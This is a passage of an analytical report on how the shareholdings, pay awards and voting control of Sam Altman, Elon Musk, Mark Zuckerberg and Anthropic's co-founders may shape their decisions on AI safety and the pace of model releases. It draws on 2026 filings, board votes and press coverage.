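For example, Helen Toner, one of the directors at the time, later said that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund without telling his fellow directors, while presenting himself as independent and "with no financial interest in the company", according to Quartz. The fund may not have made him any money, since legal ownership of a fund does not necessarily entitle the owner to its profits, but the board could not assess his interest in the fund without knowing about it.

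After Altman returned, a new board strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and set up an audit committee to review possible conflicts involving directors and officers. The board did not publish the policy. Altman has testified about how he interprets a recusal, but outsiders do not know which investments he must disclose, whether he must ever sell one, or how often the committee has blocked a deal. Many listed companies go further and bar top executives from taking significant stakes in outside ventures.

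Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended the arrangements in 2024, saying that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments" and that the audit committee was fully independent. Taylor is better placed than any outsider to know whether this is true, but outsiders can't check how demanding the rules are without seeing the policy.

The finances of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, further weaken recusal as a safeguard. He holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund, according to the letter that the House Oversight Committee (2026) sent to Altman on May 8. If Altman stepped aside and Brockman took over a decision about one of those companies, Brockman might still profit from it. None of the reports on Helion identifies Brockman as the decision-maker in that case.

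### Official inquiries

In its letter, the committee opened an inquiry into whether nonprofits' money is being used to "artificially inflate valuations" of companies in which their executives have an interest. It gave OpenAI until May 22 to provide a briefing and all of its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. The letter's account of Helion is based on press reports, so it does not independently confirm them.

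Four days later, ten Republican state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine OpenAI's documents before any stock market listing. They wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions". The SEC declined to comment. Reuters reported only a request for an investigation, although 新智元 presents it as an SEC investigation.

A coalition of state attorneys general opened a separate investigation of OpenAI in June. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) lists subpoena topics that include advertising, health data and the treatment of minors, but not Altman's investments.

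A listing would probably reveal more than any of these inquiries has, because US rules require companies going public to disclose significant transactions in which their executives have a material interest. OpenAI announced on June 8 that it had confidentially filed the first paperwork, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the process to bring closer scrutiny of Altman's portfolio. But Fortune reported that Altman confirmed in September that OpenAI would not list in 2026, saying AI safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment". Brockman has since said he thinks the company will be ready in 2027, according to Sostav's *OpenAI будет готова к выходу на IPO в 2027 году*. The delay, which may well be good for safety, also postpones the disclosures.

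### The link to safety decisions

Altman's outside investments give him a much weaker reason to rush a model than a large block of OpenAI shares would. A 10% fall in OpenAI's valuation would cost Brockman billions but would cost Altman almost nothing directly. If the same setback led investors to expect less demand for electricity and cut Helion's valuation by 5%, Altman would lose about $200 million on a $4.1 billion stake. Delaying a model by a few months would probably cost him less than that, because Helion's value depends mainly on whether its machines work, and OpenAI's right to buy power runs until 2035.

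A long slowdown across the industry would affect Altman more. OpenAI has promised to spend $665 billion on chips, energy and data centres, according to 新智元's account of the confidential filing. Altman told the court that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing resources. The spending helps companies such as Helion and Cerebras, and it depends on the belief that AI will keep needing far more computing power. His portfolio therefore gives him a financial reason to oppose limits on how fast the industry builds, even if it gives him little reason to misjudge a particular test result. Safety tests and monitoring also need computing power, so the spending is not harmful in itself.

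In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. His investments do not show that he is insincere. The disclosure complaint is more troubling for safety, because the board relies partly on him for information about the company's models as well as its contracts. A director who learned late about the startup fund would have reason to wonder whether he had left out anything else.

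The recusals Altman described apply to contracts with companies he partly owns. Nothing public suggests that the conflict policy would exclude him from decisions about releasing models or how fast to expand OpenAI's computing capacity.

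## The case for founder control, and Elon Musk's holdings

Altman can resist investors only while OpenAI's board keeps him. Founder control would solve this problem by giving the leader enough votes to block a dismissal. Elon Musk has argued for this kind of protection for years, and he now has almost complete control of SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI.

### Musk's argument

In January 2024 Musk wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of its votes. Teslarati, a news site that follows his companies, reported that critics called this blackmail. On an earnings call soon afterwards, Musk said he wanted enough influence that shareholders could not easily vote him out, but not full control of Tesla.

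He made the same point in May 2025. "It's not a money thing," he told an interviewer, according to Fortune (2025). "It's a reasonable control thing, over the future of the company." In July 2026 he defended his majority of SpaceX's votes in an interview for The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. He said the majority protects the company's long-term goal of a colony on Mars, even if pursuing it reduces short-term profits.

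In these remarks Musk mostly worried about losing his job or his mission, but the same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could help attackers, and a six-month delay would cut the company's value by 5%. Investors who dislike the delay can sell their shares, sue, or campaign for a new chief executive. A leader who expects that may release the model despite preferring to wait. A founder with a majority of the votes can wait, and investors have little reason to start a campaign they cannot win. Such a founder's promise to halt at a dangerous threshold is also more credible, because the founder will probably still be in charge when a model reaches it.

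Musk has faced this kind of pressure at Tesla. Mint describes years of shareholder lawsuits and activists' calls for his dismissal, and presents SpaceX's voting structure as a remedy.

### From xAI to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it launched its first Grok model that November. xAI acquired X on March 28, 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX listed its shares on June 12 and raised $85.7 billion, as Mehraj reported for Reuters.

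The buyer paid in shares both times. Musk announced that the first deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion, after subtracting $12 billion of X's debt. X's owners therefore received about 29% of the merged company. The second deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. Each xAI share was exchanged for 0.1433 of a SpaceX share, which gave xAI's owners a fifth of the combined company.

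Musk controlled both sides of these two mergers, whereas in an ordinary merger each side bargains for a better price. SpaceX describes them as transactions "between entities under common control". None of the three companies had a stock market price to check the terms against.

A hypothetical example shows who loses when a merger is mispriced. Suppose a founder owns 40% of a company worth $1 trillion and 50% of one worth $250 billion, and merges them at a price that values the smaller one at $300 billion. The larger company's other shareholders lose about $23 billion, and the smaller company's other shareholders gain about $19 billion. The founder gains only about $4 billion, because the loss on the founder's stake in the larger company offsets most of the gain on the stake in the smaller one.

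Musk may have benefited more from the merger's effect on xAI. The AI business, which includes X, made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a later version of its registration document. The division that includes Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, made an operating profit of $4.4 billion. The merger gave xAI access to that income and, four months later, to the stock market. A founder with fewer votes would have had to persuade other shareholders that SpaceX should fund xAI.

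### What Musk owns

Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk holds only 46.4% of SpaceX* put Musk's stake at 6.07 billion shares when the company listed. A regulatory filing in August put the stake at 48.4%, or 6.42 billion shares, mainly because it also counted 350 million shares he can buy with options. Mehraj reported that Musk had held more than 82% of the votes since the listing.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*, multiplied the larger share count by a price of $141.29. Musk objected on X that "a bunch of it only vests on extremely crazy good outcomes for SpaceX". The table breaks down the holding by the conditions attached to it.

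| Part of the holding | Shares | Worth at $141.29 a share | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares in trusts | 849 million | $120 billion | none |
| Class B shares in trusts | 3.92 billion | $553 billion | none |
| Options on Class B shares | 350 million | about $46 billion after paying the strike price of $8.40 | already vested |
| Restricted Class B shares | 1.30 billion | $184 billion | market-value and operating targets |

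About $720 billion of the stake is not tied to targets. If SpaceX's share price fell 10%, Musk would lose about $72 billion on that portion, roughly 24 times what Greg Brockman would lose from a 10% fall in OpenAI's valuation.

A Class A share of SpaceX carries one vote and a Class B share carries ten. Musk can already vote the restricted shares, although he may never own them outright. Without them he would still cast about 79% of the votes.

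Regardless of the overall vote count, Class B shareholders also elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, and only they can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. Musk holds about 94% of Class B, so he cannot be removed from these roles without his consent.

Other shareholders have few ways to challenge Musk. SpaceX is exempt from the stock exchange's requirement that most directors be independent, because he controls the vote. Its bylaws bar class actions and jury trials in disputes over how the company is run. To sue directors on the company's behalf, shareholders must together own 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price.

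### The SpaceX and Tesla awards

Musk's salary at SpaceX has been $54,080 since 2019, so almost all of his potential pay there comes from two awards of restricted shares. Tesla's shareholders approved a third award in November 2025.

| Award | Shares | Market-value targets | Operating targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, January 2026 | 1 billion, in 15 parts | $500 billion to $7.5 trillion | a permanent Mars colony of at least one million people |
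| SpaceX, March 2026 | 302 million, in 12 parts | $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion | data centres beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year |
| Tesla, November 2025 | about 424 million, in 12 parts | $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion | sales of cars and robots, self-driving services, and profits |

Each part of a SpaceX award vests only if the company has met both the market-value target for that part and the operating target, and Musk still works there. SpaceX had passed several of the lower market-value targets by August, but nothing had vested because it had neither a Mars colony nor the orbital data centres. Bloomberg's *Musk Could Earn $760 Billion From His SpaceX Pay Packages* (2026) puts the two awards' combined value at $760 billion if SpaceX meets the top targets.

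The March award pays Musk directly for expanding computing capacity, but its target is too distant to give him much reason to hurry any particular model. The target is 100 terawatts, about 100,000 times the capacity of SpaceX's two main data centres, which have about one gigawatt. Delaying the next version of Grok by three months would barely change his chance of reaching it. A lasting legal limit on computing could end that chance, so the award gives him a reason to oppose one.

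The March award is also the best evidence for Musk's claim that control matters more to him than money. It replaced an xAI award that depended only on the company's valuation and his continued employment. Musk had already met the first target and received 25 million Class A shares, which would have been worth about $3.6 billion in August. He gave up those shares and the chance to earn the rest without an operating target, in exchange for restricted Class B shares that carry ten votes each immediately. But $3.6 billion is only about 0.5% of the value of the shares he holds that aren't tied to targets, and he already controlled SpaceX before the exchange.

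Tesla's award has nearer targets. Each of its 12 parts is worth about 1% of the company, and Musk earns a part by meeting one market-value target and one operating target. The product targets are 20 million cars delivered, 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's self-driving software, one million humanoid robots and one million robotaxis in service. Other targets require annual profits of up to $400 billion before items such as interest and tax. Most of the products depend on AI, so the award gives Musk an incentive to sell AI, though it has no target for computing capacity.

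In *How Elon Musk used capitalism to build a corporate empire*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly says the Tesla award could be worth up to $1 trillion and calls voting control its "real prize". Musk owned about 20% of Tesla in November 2025, so the full award would take him past the 25% he had asked for.

None of the targets in the three awards measures the safety of an AI model. A serious accident would reduce Musk's payout only if it hurt the share price, sales or profits, or led governments to restrict the technology.

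### Dealings among Musk's companies

In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI. The merger turned that investment into SpaceX stock, and SpaceX's prospectus lists Tesla as the owner of 19 million shares, less than 1% of the company. Tesla also supplies xAI, which bought $506 million of goods and services from it in 2025 and $303 million more in the first four months of 2026, mostly large batteries called Megapacks.

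SpaceX and Tesla are also developing AI together. They are building Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to do office work on computers, and planning Terafab, a factory to make chips and other computing hardware. Intel joined Terafab in April 2026. When SpaceX filed its prospectus, the two companies had not agreed on the financial terms of these projects or on who would own the resulting technology.

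Those terms matter to Musk because he owns a larger share of SpaceX than of Tesla. Excluding his restricted shares, he owns about 39% of SpaceX, so each dollar of value that moves to it from Tesla makes him roughly 20 cents richer. Tesla's other shareholders bear the loss unless they also own SpaceX.

SpaceX warns investors that some of its directors and important employees also work for Musk's other companies or sit on their boards. Ira Ehrenpreis, for example, is a director of both SpaceX and Tesla. SpaceX's charter allows Musk to compete with the company and to take business opportunities elsewhere.

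Another director has a large financial interest in the AI business. Antonio Gracias runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI under three agreements totaling $20.2 billion. Valor's funds also own about 500 million SpaceX shares. If Gracias had doubts about xAI's expansion, raising them could cost his own firm money.

SpaceX has promised that its audit committee will review deals between the company and its insiders, and that members with an interest in a deal will not vote on it. This rule is stricter than Altman's recusal at OpenAI, which left him free to promote a deal. But the committee's members come from the board, and Musk's votes decide who sits on it.

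SpaceX also sells computing capacity to Anthropic, one of xAI's main rivals. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports a contract worth $1.25 billion a month. Over a full year that would be $15 billion, nearly five times the AI division's 2025 revenue. According to O'Reilly, when a supporter questioned the deal, Musk replied that SpaceX would be "worth more than the rest of Earth" if it achieved its long-term goals.

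The contract weakens one reason for Musk to race, since SpaceX earns money from AI even if Grok falls behind Claude. It also gives him a financial interest in his competitor's growth, because SpaceX would have a harder time selling computing capacity if a safety scare led Anthropic and other developers to train fewer models.

### How control affects caution

Voting control protects a founder from investors equally well whether the founder is cautious or reckless. OpenAI's directors removed Altman, though only for five days. SpaceX's directors could not remove Musk over a dangerous model, and he could replace most of them if they tried. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, which gives him similar protection.

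Musk also has far more control at SpaceX than he argued for at Tesla. At Tesla he denied wanting full control and asked for about 25% of the votes, so other shareholders could still have outvoted him if enough of them agreed. His reasons for wanting 25% do not justify a structure in which he can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

O'Reilly compares independent boards, shareholder votes and courts to feedback loops that let people correct a company when its goals lead to harm. He accuses Musk of removing these loops one at a time while building a powerful AI. Davis (2026), in *Does SpaceX herald a new era of corporate dictatorship?*, calls the listing the most extreme example of founders securing permanent control. Their concern applies even if Musk has good intentions, because a well-meaning founder can still misread a test result. xAI's August 2025 safety policy did not specify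 who else, if anyone, had to approve a model.

SpaceX's spending shows that Musk can ignore the market, as the case for control predicts, but so far he has used that freedom to expand. In the first quarter of 2026, the company put $7.7 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending into AI. *SpaceX races toward Musk's $1 trillion dream* (Condon, 2026) describes a further sharp increase in the second quarter. The spending pushed the shares down when SpaceX announced its second-quarter results, according to *Elon Musk delivers 'totally nuts' plan for moon robots* (Gerut, 2026), though they rose strongly over the following days. A chief executive with less control might have promised cuts, but SpaceX says it plans to increase AI spending "as quickly as we are able to deploy power and compute".

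Building data centres quickly is different from releasing unsafe models. But while voting control lets a founder refuse investors, it doesn't make the founder want to be cautious.

Voting control also does not free Musk from every financial pressure. The AI division's operating loss in 2025 was larger than Starlink's profit, so SpaceX needs outside money to keep expanding. It plans to borrow and sell more shares, and it wants a good credit rating. Lenders can refuse or charge more, and O'Reilly concedes that the bond market might provide some check on Musk. But lenders care about getting their money back, so they may favour a quick release as easily as a delay.

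Musk has proposed an outside check. He told The Economist that leading laboratories, including Chinese ones, should have a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release and report any dangers to the American and Chinese governments. "The competitors can keep each other honest," he said. The proposal would restore some of the scrutiny that his voting control removes. Rivals have the expertise to find problems, but they would also have a commercial interest in delaying his products. As he described the plan, they could only report dangers, so SpaceX would still decide whether to release Grok unless a government stepped in.

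### How much of the fortune depends on AI

Musk's wealth depends less on AI than Brockman's does, but how much less is hard to measure. AI, including X, produced 17% of SpaceX's revenue in 2025, and the merger terms made xAI 20% of the combined company. But 61% of SpaceX's capital spending in 2025 went to AI, and AI makes up $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion market that SpaceX hopes to serve, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk to Seize Total Control of SpaceX IPO*. Investors who believe that estimate are probably paying mostly for AI. Since the merger, xAI has had no separate valuation that would show how much of SpaceX's value comes from AI.

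If AI is a fifth of SpaceX's value, a 10% fall in the AI business's value would reduce the company's value by 2%. Musk would lose about $14 billion on the shares and options without targets. That is nearly five times what Brockman would lose if OpenAI's value fell by 10%, but it is a smaller share of his holdings: 2% of Musk's SpaceX wealth, compared with 10% of Brockman's stake.

Ordinary swings in SpaceX's share price affect Musk's wealth far more than a short delay to one model would, so the financial case for rushing a model is weak. SpaceX's value rose to $2.6 trillion in the days after the listing and had fallen to $1.6 trillion by the time of the Economist interview in July. The fall cost Musk nearly $400 billion on paper. A long halt to AI development would matter more than a short delay, because it would undermine the market that SpaceX has told investors to expect.

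Musk could reduce this exposure without giving up control. Class B shares generally become Class A when their owner sells them, and other people hold fewer than 500 million Class B shares. If Musk sold or gave away every share he owns outright, his restricted shares would make up about three-quarters of the remaining Class B shares. He could still elect most of the board, and nobody else could dismiss him. Wanting to be free of investors might therefore justify keeping his voting control, but it gives him no reason to keep a $720 billion stake.

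## Mark Zuckerberg's controlling stake in Meta

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, although he owns less than a seventh of its shares. Musk, by comparison, owns close to half of SpaceX.

### Shares, votes and pay

Like SpaceX, Meta has Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that the company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, lists Zuckerberg with 341.8 million Class B shares on April 1, out of 342.4 million. There were also 2.196 billion Class A shares. His part of the company's value is therefore

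341.8 million ÷ (2,196 million + 342.4 million) = 13.5%,

while his part of the votes is

(341.8 million × 10) ÷ (2,196 million + 342.4 million × 10) = 60.8%.

Meta's other shareholders together could not outvote Zuckerberg, and new shares for employees will not change this soon. If Meta delivered every stock unit outstanding at the end of 2025, he would still have just under 13% of the value and just under 60% of the votes.

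Meta pays Zuckerberg a salary of $1 a year and gives him no bonus or new shares. It reported total compensation of $25.1 million for him in 2025, nearly all of it for security and travel. The company spent $8.5 million protecting him at his homes and on personal trips, gave him a $14 million allowance for his family's security, and paid $2.5 million for his personal use of private aircraft.

These sums are tiny compared with the value of his shares. *Meta Platforms (ex Facebook) Aktie News* (2026), from finanzen.ch, gives a share price of $641.37 on December 2, which values his Class B shares at $219 billion. A seven-cent move in the price changes their value by as much as his entire reported compensation for 2025. A 10% move changes it by $21.9 billion, about seven times the effect of a 10% move on Brockman's OpenAI stake and less than a third of the effect on Musk's SpaceX stake.

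In early 2026, Meta's management, with advice from a pay consultant, reviewed whether the company's pay plans encourage excessive risk and concluded that they do not. That finding has little bearing on Zuckerberg because his incentives come from shares he already owns.

Meta also bars executives from hedging, or buying contracts that pay out if the share price falls, so Zuckerberg remains exposed to losses. He may borrow against his shares, but only up to 5% of the value of his holding, or about $11 billion at the December price. In April he had pledged 12 million shares, 3.5% of his holding, so a lender is unlikely to force him into a large sale.

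### What a delayed model would cost him

Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Barchart's *Meta Stock Just Got Hammered* (2026). If Meta holds back a new model for three months, people keep using Instagram and advertisers keep paying, whereas a company that sells only AI would be delaying its main product.

If frontier models accounted for a fifth of Meta's value and all of OpenAI's, and a delay reduced that part of each company's value by 5%, Zuckerberg would lose 1% of the value of his stake and Brockman 5%. Zuckerberg would still lose more money, about $2.2 billion against $1.5 billion, because his stake is much larger. The one-fifth figure is invented, since there is no way to tell from Meta's share price how much investors are paying for its models.

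AI also helps Meta sell advertising. *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed* (Roytburg, 2026) describes an AI system that makes Meta's adverts 15.7% better at turning viewers into customers. A delay that affected such systems would cost more than the example suggests, but Meta can usually keep improving its adverts while it tests a separate model for release.

If Meta had to postpone its own model, it could also earn money by renting out some of the idle machines in its data centres. Zuckerberg told analysts in July that other companies were offering to rent Meta's computing power for much more than Meta had paid for it. Meta was in early talks with Anthropic about a deal worth up to $10 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Meta shares tumble as Mark Zuckerberg tries to sell his vision* (2026). But Zuckerberg called it "foolish" to sell all the computing power for a short-term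 profit, and expects to earn more by selling AI services.

Zuckerberg also has a competitive reason to hurry. Meta's Llama models fell behind those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in 2025, and he spent hundreds of millions of dollars hiring researchers to catch up. When Meta (2026) reported its first-quarter results, he promised to bring "personal superintelligence to billions of people". He has staked his reputation on that promise, so he may dislike a delay for reasons largely unrelated to the share price.

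### The fall of July 2026

AI spending can lower Zuckerberg's wealth even when no model is late. Meta published its second-quarter results after the market closed on July 29, 2026, and its shares fell at once. Early reports of the fall ranged from 7% to 10% because they used after-hours prices, which can move sharply on few trades. The next day's close is a better measure. The shares closed at $585.61 on July 29, according to Reportify's *Meta stock plunges 9% overnight; Here's why* (2026), and near $539 on July 30, according to Barchart. That fall of about 8% took roughly $118 billion off Meta's value and $16 billion off Zuckerberg's stake.

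Meta's accounts support both causes that Tolomia (2026) gives in *Meta's stock sank after legal charges and AI spending eroded its profit*. Meta earned $6.18 a share when analysts expected $7.22, a total shortfall of about $2.7 billion. It had booked $2.4 billion in legal charges and $1.2 billion in severance, which could explain the whole shortfall if analysts had not allowed for them. Operating income fell 8%, but chief financial officer Susan Li said it would have risen 9% without those charges, as Khaleej Times reported in *Meta cash flow craters as Zuckerberg doubles down on AI spending* (2026).

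The AI spending has mainly reduced Meta's cash flow. Meta spent $31.1 billion on data centres, chips and other long-lived equipment, nearly twice as much as a year earlier. Its free cash flow, the money left from operations after such spending, fell 91% to $784 million. Accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, so most of this spending will reduce profits in later years. Meta also raised the low end of its forecast for 2026 capital spending to $130 billion, and its revenue forecast disappointed investors.

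Nobody can divide the 8% fall precisely among these causes, but other falls suggest that spending mattered. A week earlier, Alphabet's shares lost more than 7% after it raised its spending plans and reported negative free cash flow for the first time since its 2004 listing. They fell despite an 82% rise in its cloud-computing revenue, Fortune (2026) noted. Meta's shares had fallen more than 11% in October 2025 after it announced record AI spending, a fall that reduced Zuckerberg's wealth by $29 billion in a day, according to IBTimes UK's *Inside Meta's AI Meltdown* (2025).

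Share price pressure of this kind has mixed effects on safety. It gives Zuckerberg a reason to build data centres more slowly, but also to release products sooner, so that investors can see some income from the ones he has already built. Analysts on the July call repeatedly asked him how Meta would make money from AI. The company had also borrowed $24.9 billion in the quarter, and lenders will want to see that income too.

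### The case for letting him keep control

After the July results, Zuckerberg told analysts that his "personal bet" was that people who invested in the effort would do well from it, Roytburg reported. He did not promise cuts. A chief executive whom shareholders could dismiss might have found it harder to take that position after losing them $118 billion.

Meta's board argues that the ten-vote shares let directors and managers concentrate on the long term, and it cites unnamed studies finding that companies with unequal votes can perform well. Musk makes a similar argument about SpaceX's plans for Mars. Such voting control would also protect an unpopular decision to hold back a model, as Meta did with Muse in 2026.

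Meta's record gives the argument some support. In 2022 investors were angry about Zuckerberg's spending on the metaverse, virtual worlds where he hoped people would work and socialise. A $100 investment in Meta shares at the end of 2020 was worth $44 two years later. Zuckerberg kept his job, and by the end of 2025 the investment was worth $243.

However, $100 invested in the group of companies that Meta compares itself with had grown to $445. The metaverse has not paid off either. Reality Labs, the division that builds it, has lost more than $80 billion, and its revenue was only $431 million in the second quarter of 2026. Advertising drove the recovery. Zuckerberg's control let him persist with an unpopular investment, but it also left no one in a position to stop a bad one.

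### Shareholders' attempts to end the ten-vote shares

In June 2015, shareholders rejected a proposal for one vote per share (Fortune, 2015). Supporters have proposed it again several times since. In 2026, the pension plan of NorthStar Asset Management, an investment firm, asked the board to phase out the extra votes and suggested doing so within seven years. It complained of privacy fines, harm to children's mental health and "uncontrolled AI spending".

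Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) reports 1,312,681,056 votes for the proposal and 3,647,675,248 against it on May 27, which is 26% support. If Zuckerberg cast all of his roughly 3.42 billion votes against it, only about 229 million other votes opposed it, and support among the other shareholders was about 85%. Supporters give similar figures for earlier years, with 84% for 2024 in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* and 88% for 2025 in NorthStar's statement.

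The 85% is an estimate because Meta does not report votes by share class. It is still fairly reliable, because Zuckerberg has far more votes than were cast for the proposal and there were only 8 million abstentions, so he must have cast most of his votes against it. ICCR (2026), an investor coalition, supported a separate proposal to make Meta report votes by share class.

The same subtraction works for other proposals at the meeting.

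| Proposal | Votes for | Votes against | Estimated support without Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a vote on executive pay every year | 1.35 billion | 3.62 billion | 87% |
| Give each share one vote | 1.31 billion | 3.65 billion | 85% |
| Publish results by share class | 1.00 billion | 3.96 billion | 65% |
| Report on the use of data in AI | 504 million | 4.45 billion | 33% |
| Assess data protection in AI chatbots | 328 million | 4.63 billion | 21% |
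| Report on tying executive pay to child safety | 169 million | 4.78 billion | 11% |

Other shareholders clearly want more power over Meta, but most of them voted against the proposals on AI and child safety. None of these proposals dealt with testing or delaying a frontier model, so the votes are only indirect evidence, but they give little reason to expect that equal voting rights per share would make Meta more cautious.

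Most of these shareholders apparently want the power to remove Zuckerberg, but they do not seem to want to use it yet. If he voted for himself, about 79% of the other votes for or against his re-election as a director were also in his favor.

One director, John Elkann, the chief executive of the investment company Exor, faced more opposition than support among shareholders other than Zuckerberg. He received 4.11 billion votes, but without Zuckerberg's he would have had about 691 million in favour and 859 million withheld. He would still have won, because twelve candidates stood for twelve seats and withheld votes do not block an election. Elkann sits on the committee that reviews Meta's share structure for the board. The board describes all its directors except Zuckerberg as independent, and under stock exchange rules they are, but each can keep the seat only with Zuckerberg's consent.

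Meta may have considered a new share structure. According to a finanzen.ch headline from November 27, 2026, the company had put one on hold. The headline did not specify whether the plan would have strengthened or weakened Zuckerberg's control.

### The promise to give away 99%

In December 2015, after the birth of their first daughter, Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised to give away 99% of their Facebook shares, then worth about $45 billion, during their lives. The couple give mainly through the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which is a limited liability company. Unlike a charitable foundation, a limited liability company can invest for profit and pay for political campaigns, and the law does not require it to give away a minimum amount each year.

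Zuckerberg still controls the shares he moved into CZI Holdings. Meta's proxy statement lists 109.4 million Class B shares under that company, worth about $70 billion at the December price. A trust owns CZI Holdings, and Zuckerberg is the trust's only trustee. He decides how to vote the shares and whether to sell them, so they count as part of his 13.5% stake.

The proxy statement also lists 639,347 Class A shares that belong to Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, the couple's medical research organisation. Zuckerberg votes these shares but has no financial interest in them. They are worth about $410 million, less than 0.2% of the value of his own stake.

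That figure understates what the couple have given, because it leaves out shares that they or their charities have sold. Zuckerberg had about 420 million shares when he made the promise and has 342 million now, so they have given away at most roughly a fifth of his holding in ten years. The share may be smaller, because some of the sales may have paid for things other than charity. The couple still have most of the promise to carry out, but they have not broken it, since it allows them the rest of their lives.

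If they carry out the promise, Zuckerberg will eventually keep little of what he gains from a higher share price. A 10% rise would add $219 million to the value of 1% of his present holding. He can still change his mind until he transfers the shares, because a promise in a public letter is not a binding contract.

The promise also conflicts with his control of Meta, because his ten-vote shares, like Musk's, normally become one-vote shares when he sells or gives them away. Based on the April share count, Zuckerberg could sell or give away about 110 million shares, roughly a third of his holding, before losing his majority. If he gave away 99%, he would have about 1.3% of the votes. He can keep his majority for many years without breaking the promise, but only if he delays most of the giving.

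## The stakes and voting power of Anthropic's co-founders

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised most of their wealth to charity, but each still holds stock worth nearly $30 billion. They could give away their entire fortunes and still control most shareholder votes, because most of their voting power comes from a single share that has no claim on the company's profits. Zuckerberg, by contrast, would eventually lose control of Meta if he gave away his shares, because his votes come with them.

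### Seven nearly equal stakes

The founders left OpenAI together and started Anthropic in 2021. Their holdings became public when Anthropic filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. An amendment on November 2 filled in most of the figures left blank in the first version, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*.

The table uses share counts that the Indian newspaper Financial Express reported from the prospectus. The last column values each founder's remaining shares at $121.04, the December 3 closing price given in UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

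| Co-founder | Role | Shares before the listing | Shares after it | Worth at $121.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom Brown | chief compute officer | 244,173,040 | 240,794,662 | $29.1 billion |
| Sam McCandlish | chief architect | 243,383,850 | 240,005,472 | $29.1 billion |
| Christopher Olah | head of interpretability research | 242,882,420 | 239,504,042 | $29.0 billion |
| Jared Kaplan | chief science officer | 242,351,170 | 238,972,792 | $28.9 billion |
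| Jack Clark | head of the Anthropic Institute | 242,271,840 | 238,893,462 | $28.9 billion |
| Daniela Amodei | president and board chair | 241,408,940 | 238,030,562 | $28.8 billion |
| Dario Amodei | chief executive | 240,637,980 | 237,259,602 | $28.7 billion |

The chief executive has the smallest stake of the co-founders. Five of the others hold between 1.6 million and 3.5 million more shares than he does. His sister Daniela holds less than 0.8 million more, and her count includes options and stock units that belong to her husband.

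Each founder's total includes 2,185,400 options and 639,500 stock units, together about 1.2% of the holding. The dollar figures in the table ignore the options' strike price, so they are slightly too high. Even if the options were worthless, the error would be only about $265 million per founder.

Dario Amodei can also vote 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds, accounts at charities whose donors recommend where the money goes. The funds have given him irrevocable proxies, which let him vote the shares permanently. Under the rules for beneficial ownership, these shares bring his total before the listing to 245,259,100, the highest of the seven, but he cannot spend the money from them. Some estimates of his wealth still include them. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* repeats a Reuters estimate of $20.07 billion at the offering price, which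 matches the larger count and so overstates his own stake by about $380 million.

Technology founders rarely divide their company this evenly. iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic*, a Greek report on the first version of the S-1, contrasts Anthropic with Snap, whose two founders kept about 89% of the votes when it listed in 2017. The report gave each of the six founders other than Brown between 232 million and 243 million shares, a wider range than in the amended filing.

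Neither the filing's cover pages nor the press coverage explains how the founders came to split the stock equally. The identical numbers of options and stock units suggest a policy of paying all seven the same regardless of their jobs. Past gifts or sales could account for the small remaining differences. For example, if Dario Amodei donated the shares in the charitable funds, he once held slightly more than Brown.

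### The listing of November 2026

Anthropic set the offering price at $83 on November 18, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. Each founder sold 3,378,378 shares, for about $280 million before fees and tax. Together they sold 23,648,646 shares, the same number that Anthropic (2026) attributes to "certain selling stockholders", so no other existing shareholder sold in the offering.

The founders seem to have chosen a dollar amount and calculated the number of shares from it. Anthropic had expected a price between $70 and $78, and at the midpoint of $74, 3,378,378 shares are worth almost exactly $250 million. WOKV, a Florida radio station that carried ABC's report, gives the same expected figure. The higher final price brought each founder another $30 million.

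These sales made up about 2% of the offering's $93.5 billion. Anthropic received the other $91.6 billion and raised a further $26 billion by selling non-voting shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the listing the biggest in history.

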